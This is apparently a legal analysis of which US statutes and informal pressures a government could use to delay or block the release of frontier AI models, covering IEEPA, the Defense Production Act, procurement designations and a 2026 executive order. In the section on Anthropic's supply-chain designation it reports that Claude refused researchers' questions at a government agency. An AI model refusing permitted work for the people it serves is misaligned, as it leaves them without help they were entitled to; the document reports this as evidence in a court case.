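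No court has decided whether a model's weights are informational materials, and the Institute for Law & AI treats the question as open. The wording helps the developer, because weights store what the model learned from its training data, and CD-ROMs, which Congress listed, often carried software. The government would answer that most of the other examples are things people read, watch or listen to. As the institute points out in discussing whether weights count as speech, they tell a computer what to do and mean nothing to a human reader.

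A model's answers look much more like the listed examples, since they are mostly text and images. But the Treasury Department, which administers most sanctions, limits the exemption to materials "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction, and a chatbot writes its answer only after the customer asks. In 2011 a federal appeals court accepted that limit, deferring to the Treasury's reading of the statute, when it upheld the conviction of Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer who had marketed software to Iranian companies. The Supreme Court abolished that kind of deference in 2024, so a developer in another part of the country could challenge the limit again.

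The exemption has an exception for exports that the government already controls under certain provisions of export law, and for material covered by the espionage laws. Model weights are no longer on the control list, so this exception would not obviously apply to them today. If the Commerce Department first restricted a model by letter, as it did in June, the government could argue that the model had become a controlled export and lost its protection. A judge would then have to decide how the exception applies now, because it still refers to an export statute that Congress largely repealed in 2018.

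### The TikTok and WeChat injunctions

The closest test of these rules on a digital service came in 2020. On 6 August Trump issued orders under IEEPA against TikTok, the video app of the Chinese company ByteDance, and WeChat, the messaging app of the Chinese company Tencent. He relied on an emergency he had declared in 2019 over communications technology from foreign adversaries. In September the Commerce Department specified that the orders would bar app stores from offering the apps and their updates, and American companies from hosting them or carrying their traffic.

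TikTok sued in Washington, where Judge Carl Nichols blocked the app-store ban on 27 September, hours before it was due to start. The government argued that it was regulating business deals between companies, not users' videos. Nichols found that the ban would still stop Americans from exchanging videos, photographs and news with people abroad, and that IEEPA forbids the president to do this even indirectly. Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Philadelphia agreed on 30 October, in a case brought by three TikTok creators. Nichols blocked the remaining restrictions in December.

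WeChat's American users won their injunction in San Francisco on 19 September. Judge Laurel Beeler based it on the First Amendment's protection of speech rather than the Berman Amendment.

These were preliminary rulings by trial judges, and no appeals court reviewed them on the merits, because Biden withdrew the orders in June 2021. In 2024, Congress passed a new statute to make ByteDance sell TikTok or lose its American market.

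The TikTok rulings would partly help an AI company. They suggest that a president who ordered cloud and payment companies to stop dealing with a model could not avoid the exemption for informational materials by saying that the order left the model's answers alone. But TikTok's users were exchanging videos that people had made, while an AI model writes programs and carries out tasks on request, so the government would call it a service or a tool. The government could also cite the Commerce Department's June 2024 ban on sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, which relied on the same 2019 emergency. Kaspersky closed its American business, and no court considered whether its software was informational material.

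### Learning Resources v. Trump

In 2025 Trump became the first president to impose tariffs under IEEPA. After declaring emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, he put a 25% duty on most Canadian and Mexican goods and a duty of at least 10% on goods from every trading partner. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145%. Small businesses and 12 states sued. The government relied on the president's power under IEEPA to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property.

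On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The ruling upheld a lower court's decision against both sets of tariffs, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a tariff is a tax and that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. He added that many statutes let officials "regulate" something, but that the government could not name one in which that word included the power to tax.

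The six justices in the majority disagreed about whether they needed to rely on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise any executive power of vast economic or political importance. The Court had earlier used the doctrine to reject Biden's cancellation of $430 billion in student debt and a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people.

- Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett applied the doctrine. They rejected the government's argument that emergency statutes should be exempt from it.
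- Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought it unnecessary, because an ordinary reading of IEEPA already ruled out tariffs.
- Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented. They accept the doctrine, but found that Congress had clearly authorised tariffs. They also argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs.

Only three justices applied the doctrine, so the U.S. Supreme Court has not established that it governs IEEPA. Even those three left the government some room to argue that the doctrine is weaker for powers other than tariffs. Roberts emphasised that the president has no tariff power of his own in peacetime, and he did not say how the doctrine would apply to other powers that touch foreign affairs. Gorsuch wrote that the doctrine may have less force where the president and Congress have overlapping authority.

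### What the tariff ruling means for a hold

An order that stops a developer from serving foreign customers is much closer to IEEPA's text than a tariff. The act expressly lets the president block and prohibit transactions, but it never mentions tariffs. Roberts gave blocking and prohibiting transactions as examples of what the act allows, citing a past ban on diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone. Kavanaugh noted that neither the plaintiffs nor the majority disputed the president's power to stop all imports from a country.

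The ruling therefore limits presidents less than some commentary suggests. The Cato Institute's *IEEPA tariffs and Supreme Court* describes a hypothetical later president who links fossil fuels to foreign adversaries and bans imports of petrol cars. It argues that a victory for Trump would have given her a clear roadmap. But an import ban raises no revenue, and the Court left presidents the power to impose one. The same is true of a ban on a foreign AI model.

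The ruling does limit a government's ability to charge money for lifting a hold. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a president could use IEEPA to make American developers pass safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad. If he also demanded a share of the foreign revenue, that demand would conflict with the Court's finding that the act does not let him raise money.

The major questions doctrine would matter more if a president used IEEPA to license AI models generally, or to control what American companies sell to Americans. Gorsuch and Kavanaugh agreed on four warning signs: a new power found in an old statute, a break with the executive's earlier readings, an action outside the official's usual expertise, and vague statutory language. A domestic licensing system would show at least the first two, since presidents have used the act mainly for foreign sanctions. Kavanaugh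 added that courts are more sceptical when Congress has repeatedly declined to pass a law granting the power. An 18-day hold on two models might not count as a major question, because its economic stakes would be much smaller than those of the tariffs, which the government had said would cut the deficit by $4 trillion.

### Three releases under IEEPA

The result depends heavily on who made the model and who uses it. The table covers the case where the model is hosted and the president has declared an emergency over cyberattacks.

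| Element | US developer, American users only | US developer, foreign users | Foreign developer, American users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual and extraordinary threat | Probably holds | Probably holds | Probably holds |
| Source largely abroad | Doubtful | Plausible | Holds if the developer or its government is the threat |
| Foreign interest in the property | Fails | Holds for foreign users | Holds |
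| Power to block or prohibit | None over the release | Over foreign access only | Over the whole service |
| Berman Amendment | Does not arise | Serious, unsettled obstacle | Serious, unsettled obstacle |

Suppose first that a developer in California verifies its customers and serves only Americans. The government's best argument would be that foreign shareholders have an "interest" in the company's property. Anthropic's investors, for example, include a Singaporean sovereign wealth fund, and Global Relief's case shows how broadly a court can read that word. But most large American companies have some foreign shareholders, so this reading would give the president emergency control over much of the domestic economy. The three justices who applied the major questions doctrine to tariffs would almost certainly want clearer words from Congress. Kagan and the justices who joined her would also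 have reason to resist, because she described the act's powers as controls on foreign commerce. The president could perhaps stop a foreign employee from handling the weights, but the release to Americans could go ahead.

If the same developer offers its service worldwide, its foreign customers have an interest because they pay for access under contracts with it. The president can prohibit those transactions but gains no power over the American customers. A developer that cannot tell the two groups apart may still shut down for everyone, as Anthropic did.

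The developer's best defence would be the Berman Amendment. The developer would cite the TikTok rulings and argue that cutting off users in Paris stops the export of text and images to France. The government would reply that the model generates its answers on request. Either side could win. The government would have a better chance if it limited the order to hacking tasks and a few hostile countries, because attack code is more like a tool than a publication and export law already controls some of it.

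IEEPA is a poor fit if the developer plans to publish the weights for free. Massey (2025) points out in *AI Foundation Models and National Security* that using open-source software requires no transaction, so rules about transactions don't cover it. Foreigners may also have no property interest in the file until it is uploaded. And if weights count as information, IEEPA's exemption for information protects their export whether or not anyone pays. The government's authority would therefore be weakest just before publication, when it most needs to act.

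The president has the strongest case against a foreign model. If Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, sells access to Americans, he can point to a Chinese owner and a threat from abroad. He can then use ordinary sanctions measures to forbid American cloud companies to host the model, app stores to carry it and banks to process the payments. Moonshot could still invoke the Berman Amendment, and the amendment's exception for controlled goods would not apply because it covers only exports.

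Moonshot has also published the weights of several Kimi models, and American companies that have downloaded them no longer need to deal with Moonshot. The government could argue that the licence terms give Moonshot a continuing interest in every copy, and that IEEPA covers the "use" of such property. If a court accepted this, running the models in the United States could become illegal, but officials would still have to find the copies to enforce the ban.

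## The Defense Production Act and older emergency statutes

IEEPA gives a president little power over an American developer that serves only Americans. The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) lets the president direct American companies in the interests of national defence, even without a foreign link or a declared emergency. But Congress wrote it to increase the production of goods rather than to delay a product's release.

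Congress passed the act in September 1950, early in the Korean War. Three of its seven original titles are still in force. Title I lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers' and decide who gets supplies. Title III pays for new production capacity. Title VII includes a power to demand information from companies.

The act's definition of "national defense" is broad, and Congress has widened it several times. In October 2026 the Trump administration committed $42 million of DPA money to a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). Trump had earlier found that natural gas capacity was critical to defense operations. A president could easily make a similar finding about a frontier model.

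### Priority orders and allocation

Under the priority power, a federal agency can attach a rating to a contract, and the supplier must fill that contract before any unrated one. There are two ratings, DO and DX. If a cloud company has promised a bank a thousand chips for May and the Navy places a DO order for them, the company must fill the Navy's order first. A DX order from another agency would come before both. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, runs this system.

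The allocation power goes further, letting the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary or appropriate for national defence. He can also require a company to accept a contract it does not want. During the Korean War, officials used allocation to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian manufacturers. Wilfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime punishable by up to one year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

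The Act's priority powers are much more useful for getting access to a model than for keeping everyone from using it. An official can place a rated order for access, which the developer must fill first, but such an order needs a buyer and something to deliver. The government could try to fill a developer's servers with rated security tests to leave no capacity for customers. But the regulations forbid rated orders for more than the buyer needs, and the government would have to pay for the tests. The developer could also still release the model's weights, because uploading the file takes so little capacity.

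### The threat against Anthropic in February 2026

The Trump administration's threat to use Title I against Anthropic concerned access to its models. The Pentagon had originally agreed to a contract that barred the military from using Anthropic's Claude models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, but in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all Pentagon AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Dario Amodei and gave him until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms.

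Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, considered two demands that Hegseth might have made. One was for the existing model without the contractual restrictions. The government would have argued that this was the same product on different terms, and that the allocation power lets the president set terms. Anthropic would have replied that it did not sell unrestricted Claude to anyone, so the government was demanding a new product.

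The regulations help the company somewhat, because a supplier can normally refuse a rated order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer that will not accept its usual terms. But the Commerce Department can override a refusal on either ground. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power slightly favoured the government.

Hegseth could also have demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove the restrictions built into the model. A retrained model looks much more like a new product. In 2016 a magistrate judge in Brooklyn refused to order Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone, finding that Congress had chosen not to give courts that power. The government would have a stronger case under the DPA, which expressly allows some compulsion, but it would still need to show that the act covers products a company has never made.

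Anthropic kept its restrictions, and Hegseth used procurement law instead of issuing a DPA order. As a result, no court has decided what Title I can require of an AI developer.

### Whether allocation could stop a release

A government lawyer who wanted to use Title I for a hold would start with the power to "allocate". Allocating copper to a tank factory in 1951 meant denying it to another buyer. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used the power to stop companies from exporting certain masks, respirators and gloves without its approval, which shows that the DPA can keep a product from a willing buyer. FEMA's rule is also a counterexample to the Institute for Law & AI's claim that no government had used allocation since the Cold War.

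The Defense Production Act covers services and facilities, which plausibly include a hosted model and the data centre that runs it. The president might use the act to let a developer serve hospitals, banks and security teams first, and the public only after government tests. This would resemble the list of organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 in June 2026. It would also be easier to describe as allocation than a complete ban would be, because a ban gives the model to nobody.

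The Institute for Law & AI describes two other possibilities. The government could allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met its safety conditions, or it could order companies that didn't meet them to prioritize other work over building dangerous models. The institute calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of Title I, but notes that official guidance allows the government to use these powers against cyberattacks and terrorism.

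The argument is weakest on scarcity. FEMA stopped exports because American hospitals were short of masks. One person's use of a model does not leave less of it for others, although the computing power to run it may be limited. Title I also forbids the president to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting that market. The government might avoid this test by calling a hosted model a service rather than a material, but a judge could still question why Congress would limit the president's control over the distribution of copper more strictly than his control over the distribution of software.

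The major questions doctrine would make the government's case harder, because a general power to license AI models would be new, economically important and based on old wording. Title I could perhaps support a phased release of a hosted model while chips were short. It offers much weaker support for a total ban, and very little for stopping someone from uploading a model for free.

### Biden's reporting rule and the power to demand information

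Section 705 of the DPA, in Title VII, can give officials early warning of a model whose weights will be published. It lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer or enforce the act.

Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used this power as well as IEEPA. It required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies building the most powerful models, initially those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The companies had to describe their training runs, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. The department said in January 2024 that it had begun requiring reports.

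Earlier governments had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of an industry, including one of the AI sector in 1994, but Biden's order required continuing reports. Republican officials and some industry groups called it an overreach. One objection was that the DPA is about production, not restriction. The Institute for Law & AI found that argument legally dubious but agreed that such an aggressive peacetime use was unusual. Trump revoked the order before any court had ruled on the reporting rule.

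A reporting rule does not itself delay a release, since a developer could file its report and release the model on the same day. The rule is useful to officials because it warns them, which would give them time to prepare an export-control letter or telephone the company.

Title VII also covers voluntary agreements. Rival developers that agreed among themselves to delay their models could face an antitrust suit. Section 708 gives companies a defence if the president has approved the agreement, and the Institute for Law & AI suggests developers could use it to pause or pace their training runs. An agreement would not bind a developer that refused to join. In June 2026 Trump invoked Section 708 so that weapons makers could work together on munitions shortages, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

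### The act's expiry date

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it. Congress had done so at least 53 times by December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). It does not always act in time, and the expiring parts lapsed in October 2025. Congress restored them in November until 30 January 2026, then extended them to 30 September.

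The act did not lapse in September. Early that month, Trump signed a stopgap funding bill that extended the government's defence production powers, as The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) reported. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of part of the bill, set the new expiry date as 11 December 2026.

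By 3 December the White House budget office had asked Congress for another stopgap funding bill, lasting until 31 March 2027, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). Funding alone would not keep the DPA in force, so Congress would also have to extend the act itself. Otherwise the government would lose Title I and section 705 after 11 December, though it would keep section 708, which is permanent.

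### Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk

In early March 2026, about a week after his meeting with Amodei, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws. This was an odd step after the DPA threat because, as Rozenshtein pointed out, it is hard to argue both that a supplier is a security risk and that the military needs its product so badly that the government must compel the sale.

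Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Section 4713 of title 41, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Neither law requires a declared emergency, and both let the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its contracts and from its contractors' work on them.

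Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. On 27 August a federal judge in northern California struck down the designation under section 3252 and permanently barred the government from enforcing it. The judge called it "unlawful retaliation" for Anthropic's public criticism of how the government wanted to use AI (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

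The government won the other case on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the statute in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The majority accepted that a refusal during combat could cost lives.

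The majority also held that the government did not have to prove malice. On this reading, a supplier can be a risk because it can limit what its product does, even if it wants to help. The dissenting judge thought that FASCSA required hostile intent, as section 3252 does. The majority found no link between the designation and Anthropic's public statements, and attributed the designation to the failed contract talks. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observed that this is difficult to reconcile with the California judge's finding of retaliation.

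On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which relayed CNBC's report. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed similar pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Most such requests fail, and the FASCSA designation stands until the court acts.

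Contractors do not have to remove Anthropic's products until a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The restriction covers work under their Pentagon contracts. How far it extends to a contractor's general office software depends on the case, so a cautious company might drop Claude everywhere rather than work out where the restriction applies.

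That caution makes the designation a useful threat, because a developer may lose business from the Pentagon and some private business from its contractors. But a procurement power only controls what the government and its suppliers buy. Other customers could still subscribe to Claude throughout the dispute, and Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three months after the designation. The Commerce Department had to use export controls to get the two models taken offline.

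A government could still threaten a designation to make a developer delay a release. The concern the court accepted in September was the reliability of the military's copy, so the government would have to explain why offering a model to the public made that copy less reliable. The threat would have little effect on a company that gives its weights away and has no defence customers.

### Section 706 of the Communications Act

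Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 offers a more direct way to shut down a hosted model, but only in extreme circumstances. It lets the president close communications facilities or have the government take them over. To use this power over radio stations, he must proclaim a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or another national emergency, while for wire communications, which include cables and the equipment that serves them, he must proclaim a war or a threat of war. The wire powers expire no later than six months after the war or threat ends.

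After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the government shut down amateur radio, and President Roosevelt gave a federal board authority over other stations. The next month, Congress extended section 706 to wire facilities. In the 1950s the government relied on the section for plans to control broadcasts during an air raid, so that enemy bombers could not navigate by them. In 2010, during a dispute over whether a cybersecurity bill would create an "internet kill switch", the bill's sponsors argued that section 706 already gave the president broad power to close networks. No president has used it that way.

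An AI company's data centre may not count as a facility for wire communication. The government would argue that the act's definition includes services "incidental to" sending messages, and that a hosted model receives requests and sends answers over cables. The developer would say that its servers do the computing, while other companies carry the messages. If the developer won, the president would have to order the network companies to cut off the data centre, and that order might also disconnect hospitals and banks that use the same building.

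The other obstacle is the trigger, because a dangerous model is not a war, even if a foreign government might steal it. The president could, however, base the proclamation on a real war, such as the one the United States was fighting against Iran in 2026. The section requires him to consider a closure necessary for national security, but does not expressly require the closure to be connected with the fighting. The Institute for Law & AI places section 706's radio powers among the less promising options for overseeing AI.

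### The Invention Secrecy Act

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is unusual because it lets the government stop people from publishing information that they developed themselves, without government money or classified material. Defence agencies can inspect patent applications that may affect national security. If an agency concludes that disclosure would be harmful, the Patent Office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year in peacetime, and the government can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who wilfully breaks it can go to prison for up to two years.

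Around 6,000 secrecy orders under the Invention Secrecy Act were in force in the early 2020s. Many covered inventions that the government had paid for, but some affected private inventors. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received an order covering an encryption device. The government withdrew it within months, after he and the university objected publicly.

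AI developers can easily avoid the act, because it applies only to inventions in patent applications and they can choose not to file one. Companies do patent some AI techniques. Google, for example, has a patent on the transformer, the design behind most language models. But they generally keep the details of their newest models as trade secrets, and they would not ordinarily try to patent a model's weights.

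Suppose a developer applied to patent a new model design and then planned to publish weights that revealed it. A secrecy order could stop the publication if it arrived before the upload. If the developer hosted the model instead, users would see its answers but not the design, so the order might not prevent the release.

### Governors' emergency powers

State governors also have emergency powers, and California's matter most for AI because Anthropic and OpenAI are based there. The California Emergency Services Act of 1970 lets the governor proclaim an emergency when a disaster or "extreme peril" threatens people or property in the state on a scale that local authorities cannot handle. The Act's examples include fires, epidemics and cyberterrorism. The governor can then suspend certain state laws and regulations, commandeer private property and use all of the state's police power, its general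 authority to protect health and safety.

Suspending rules would not help with a hold, because imposing a hold means creating a new legal duty, not removing existing ones. Commandeering is more promising, but that power is meant to let the state use property, not suppress it. The state would have to pay the reasonable value of what it took, which could be billions of dollars for a frontier model. The developer might also have copies of the weights on servers in other states.

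Federal law can also limit a state's emergency powers. During California's 2001 energy crisis, Governor Gray Davis commandeered power contracts belonging to the state's two largest utilities. A federal appeals court ruled against him because federal law gave control over wholesale electricity sales to a national regulator. Congress has not created a comparable regulator for AI, so a developer challenging a state emergency order would have to find a different conflict with federal law.

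The police power gives a governor the best chance of delaying a release. Governor Gavin Newsom used it in March 2020 to order Californians to stay at home, which closed thousands of businesses that had done nothing wrong. An order telling a San Francisco company to postpone a release would affect far fewer people. But the epidemic had already reached California, while an unreleased model may not have harmed anyone. The developer would also argue that one state was controlling a product sold worldwide.

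No governor has tried to use emergency powers to delay the release of an AI model. Several states have narrowed their governors' emergency powers since the pandemic, and California has considered a separate power to shut down a model.

### The statutes compared

| Statute | Trigger | Declaration needed? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA, Title I | The president considers an order necessary or appropriate for national defence | No | Doubtful. It might support a phased release of a hosted model while computing power is scarce |
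| DPA, section 705 | The government needs information to administer or enforce the act | No | No, but it can warn officials that a model is coming |
| Supply-chain laws (10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713) | The Pentagon finds that a supplier poses a supply-chain risk | No | No. They cover only purchases by the government and its contractors |
| Communications Act, section 706 | War or threat of war; for radio, also a disaster or other national emergency | Yes, by the president | Possibly for a hosted model, if a court treats the data centre as a wire facility or the president cuts its connections |
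| Invention Secrecy Act | An agency finds that disclosing an invention in a patent application would harm national security | No | Only if the release would disclose that invention |
| California Emergency Services Act | Disaster or extreme peril in the state | Yes, by the governor | Possibly, for a developer in California, but no governor has tried |

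## Voluntary delays backed by the threat of an order

The older emergency statutes give a president little power to stop a release outright, and export controls are poorly suited to hosted models. Officials may have more success asking the developer to wait. In a voluntary hold, a developer delays a release at a government's request, without an order. The hold becomes coercive when the developer agrees mainly because it expects officials to punish a refusal. Officials need not mention a punishment if the developer already knows what they can do.

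It can be hard to tell who caused a delay. In April 2026 Anthropic chose to limit an early Mythos model to selected partners because the model was so good at hacking. When the company later planned to widen access, the White House objected, citing security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic's first decision was not a hold, but the government was responsible for at least part of the delay after it objected.

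### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic. The executive order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

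The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can use it to find out whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to select "trusted partners" who get the model early.

Under the order's wording, the 30 days come before the developer's planned release to the other trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. A model could therefore spend a month with the government and then more time with the partners before the public gets it. The order doesn't limit how long the partners' stage can last.

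An earlier draft of the executive order allowed 90 days for review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Trump rejected the draft on 21 May, saying it "could dull America's edge on AI technology". The Next Web described the 90-day review as mandatory, but Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) called the draft's system voluntary.

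Under section 3(c) of the signed order, nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. Just Security pointed out that the order invokes no statute that could support such a requirement, and expected courts to block one immediately. But the order also created a test for deciding which models are dangerous. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, called this test the scaffolding for a mandatory system.

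The disclaimer protects developers less than it appears to, because it limits only what section 3 authorises. Section 5 leaves the agencies' other legal powers untouched, so the Commerce Department could use export-control law against Fable 5 without breaching the order. Section 5 also prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court, so a developer that felt forced into the framework could not sue on the ground that the order calls it voluntary.

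### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to make GPT-5.6 available to everyone at launch. In late June, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked it to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

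OpenAI agreed. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company began a preview on 26 June with around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved. OpenAI itself announced only that their participation "has been shared with the government", which doesn't necessarily mean that officials could veto any of them.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called the limited launch "bad news". He had told staff that it was the best way to get the model widely released as soon as possible, a person familiar with his remarks told The Information. OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*. David Sacks had publicly defended the order against Anthropic, but he now warned that restricting access to American models could undercut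 Trump's AI strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, quotes this report and argues that the green light formalised government approval of releases. "Formalised" may be too strong, because "green light" was a journalist's phrase and could mean only that officials had no further objections. But OpenAI had held back the broad launch at the officials' request, so their lack of objection had much the same effect as a permit.

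### Who chooses the early users

Under the executive order, developers and officials can jointly select early users. On 17 July CNBC reported that the administration had begun dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The developers had previously made these decisions themselves, through programmes called Project Glasswing and Daybreak (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The government now exercised its role through a new cybersecurity initiative called Gold Eagle.

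CNBC's report relied on two unnamed people, and other outlets summarised it differently. Constantin wrote that the developers' partner lists now required government approval, while Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* said that future releases could require it. Officials may therefore still have been planning the system in mid-July, although they had already decided in June which organisations would regain Mythos 5.

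The White House denies that it controls releases. In early June it said in a social media post that it was not conducting AI model oversight, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). It responded to the July report by calling participation voluntary. That may be legally accurate, since no published rule makes approval compulsory, but it leaves open what officials would do to a developer that released a powerful model without their agreement.

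A bank that gets a model a month before the public can find and repair flaws in its software before criminals have the same tool, and a software company with early access can get ahead of its competitors. But DW reported that the administration had not revealed how it would vet organisations for access to Mythos. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the approvals were "almost vibes-based", as quoted by PYMNTS. The Center for American Progress warns that officials could, for example, secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart, though there is no evidence that they have done so.

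### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August and presented it to companies at the White House on 4 August. It decided not to publish the document. Companies had commented on a draft, but those at the meeting could not scan or photograph the final version. Axios reported in September that they were essentially relying on memory.

Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the presentation, the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. One source told Axios in September that the government was in effect telling developers they would know a new frontier model when they were making one.

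During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part. They encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes the tests more relevant but leaves little time between any objection and the planned launch.

The framework excludes open models and disclaims any restriction on them after release. Mistakes about these releases are the hardest for a government to correct, because nobody can recall published weights. It is unclear how officials would treat a private model that its developer intends to publish.

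The secrecy affects developers unequally. Companies that did not attend the briefing have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms (Semafor, *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Critics also fear that the government is quietly deciding who gets a head start (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Officials have a reason to keep parts of the process secret, since a published hacking test could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass it. But that does not explain why they also keep secret the deadlines, the reviewers' names and how a developer can contest a decision.

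The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to foreign testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

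The document appears to have remained private into early December. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from 26 November, still described testing under the executive order as voluntary and run by the NSA. On 3 December the White House published deadlines for a separate voluntary agreement, its AI accord with six companies. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Those deadlines concern the companies' internal controls and leave Conner's questions unanswered.

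### When a request becomes unlawful coercion

The Supreme Court has long held that officials can violate the First Amendment without issuing an order. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent distributors notices listing books and magazines it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission thanked the distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited distributors to ask what they had done in response. One distributor stopped selling the listed titles and returned its unsold copies.

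The Court rejected the commission's argument that it was only giving advice because it had no power to punish anyone. It found that people do not lightly ignore officials' thinly veiled threats of prosecution, and that the commission had created a system of censorship without the safeguards of a criminal trial.

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court unanimously applied the same principle to financial regulation. The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered the insurer Lloyd's leniency over unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held that this would violate the First Amendment if true. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not use regulatory power to coerce a private company into suppressing someone's speech.

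Courts usually consider four factors, none decisive by itself, when they decide whether a request from an official was a threat: the official's words and tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient understood the request as a threat, and whether the official mentioned any bad consequences.

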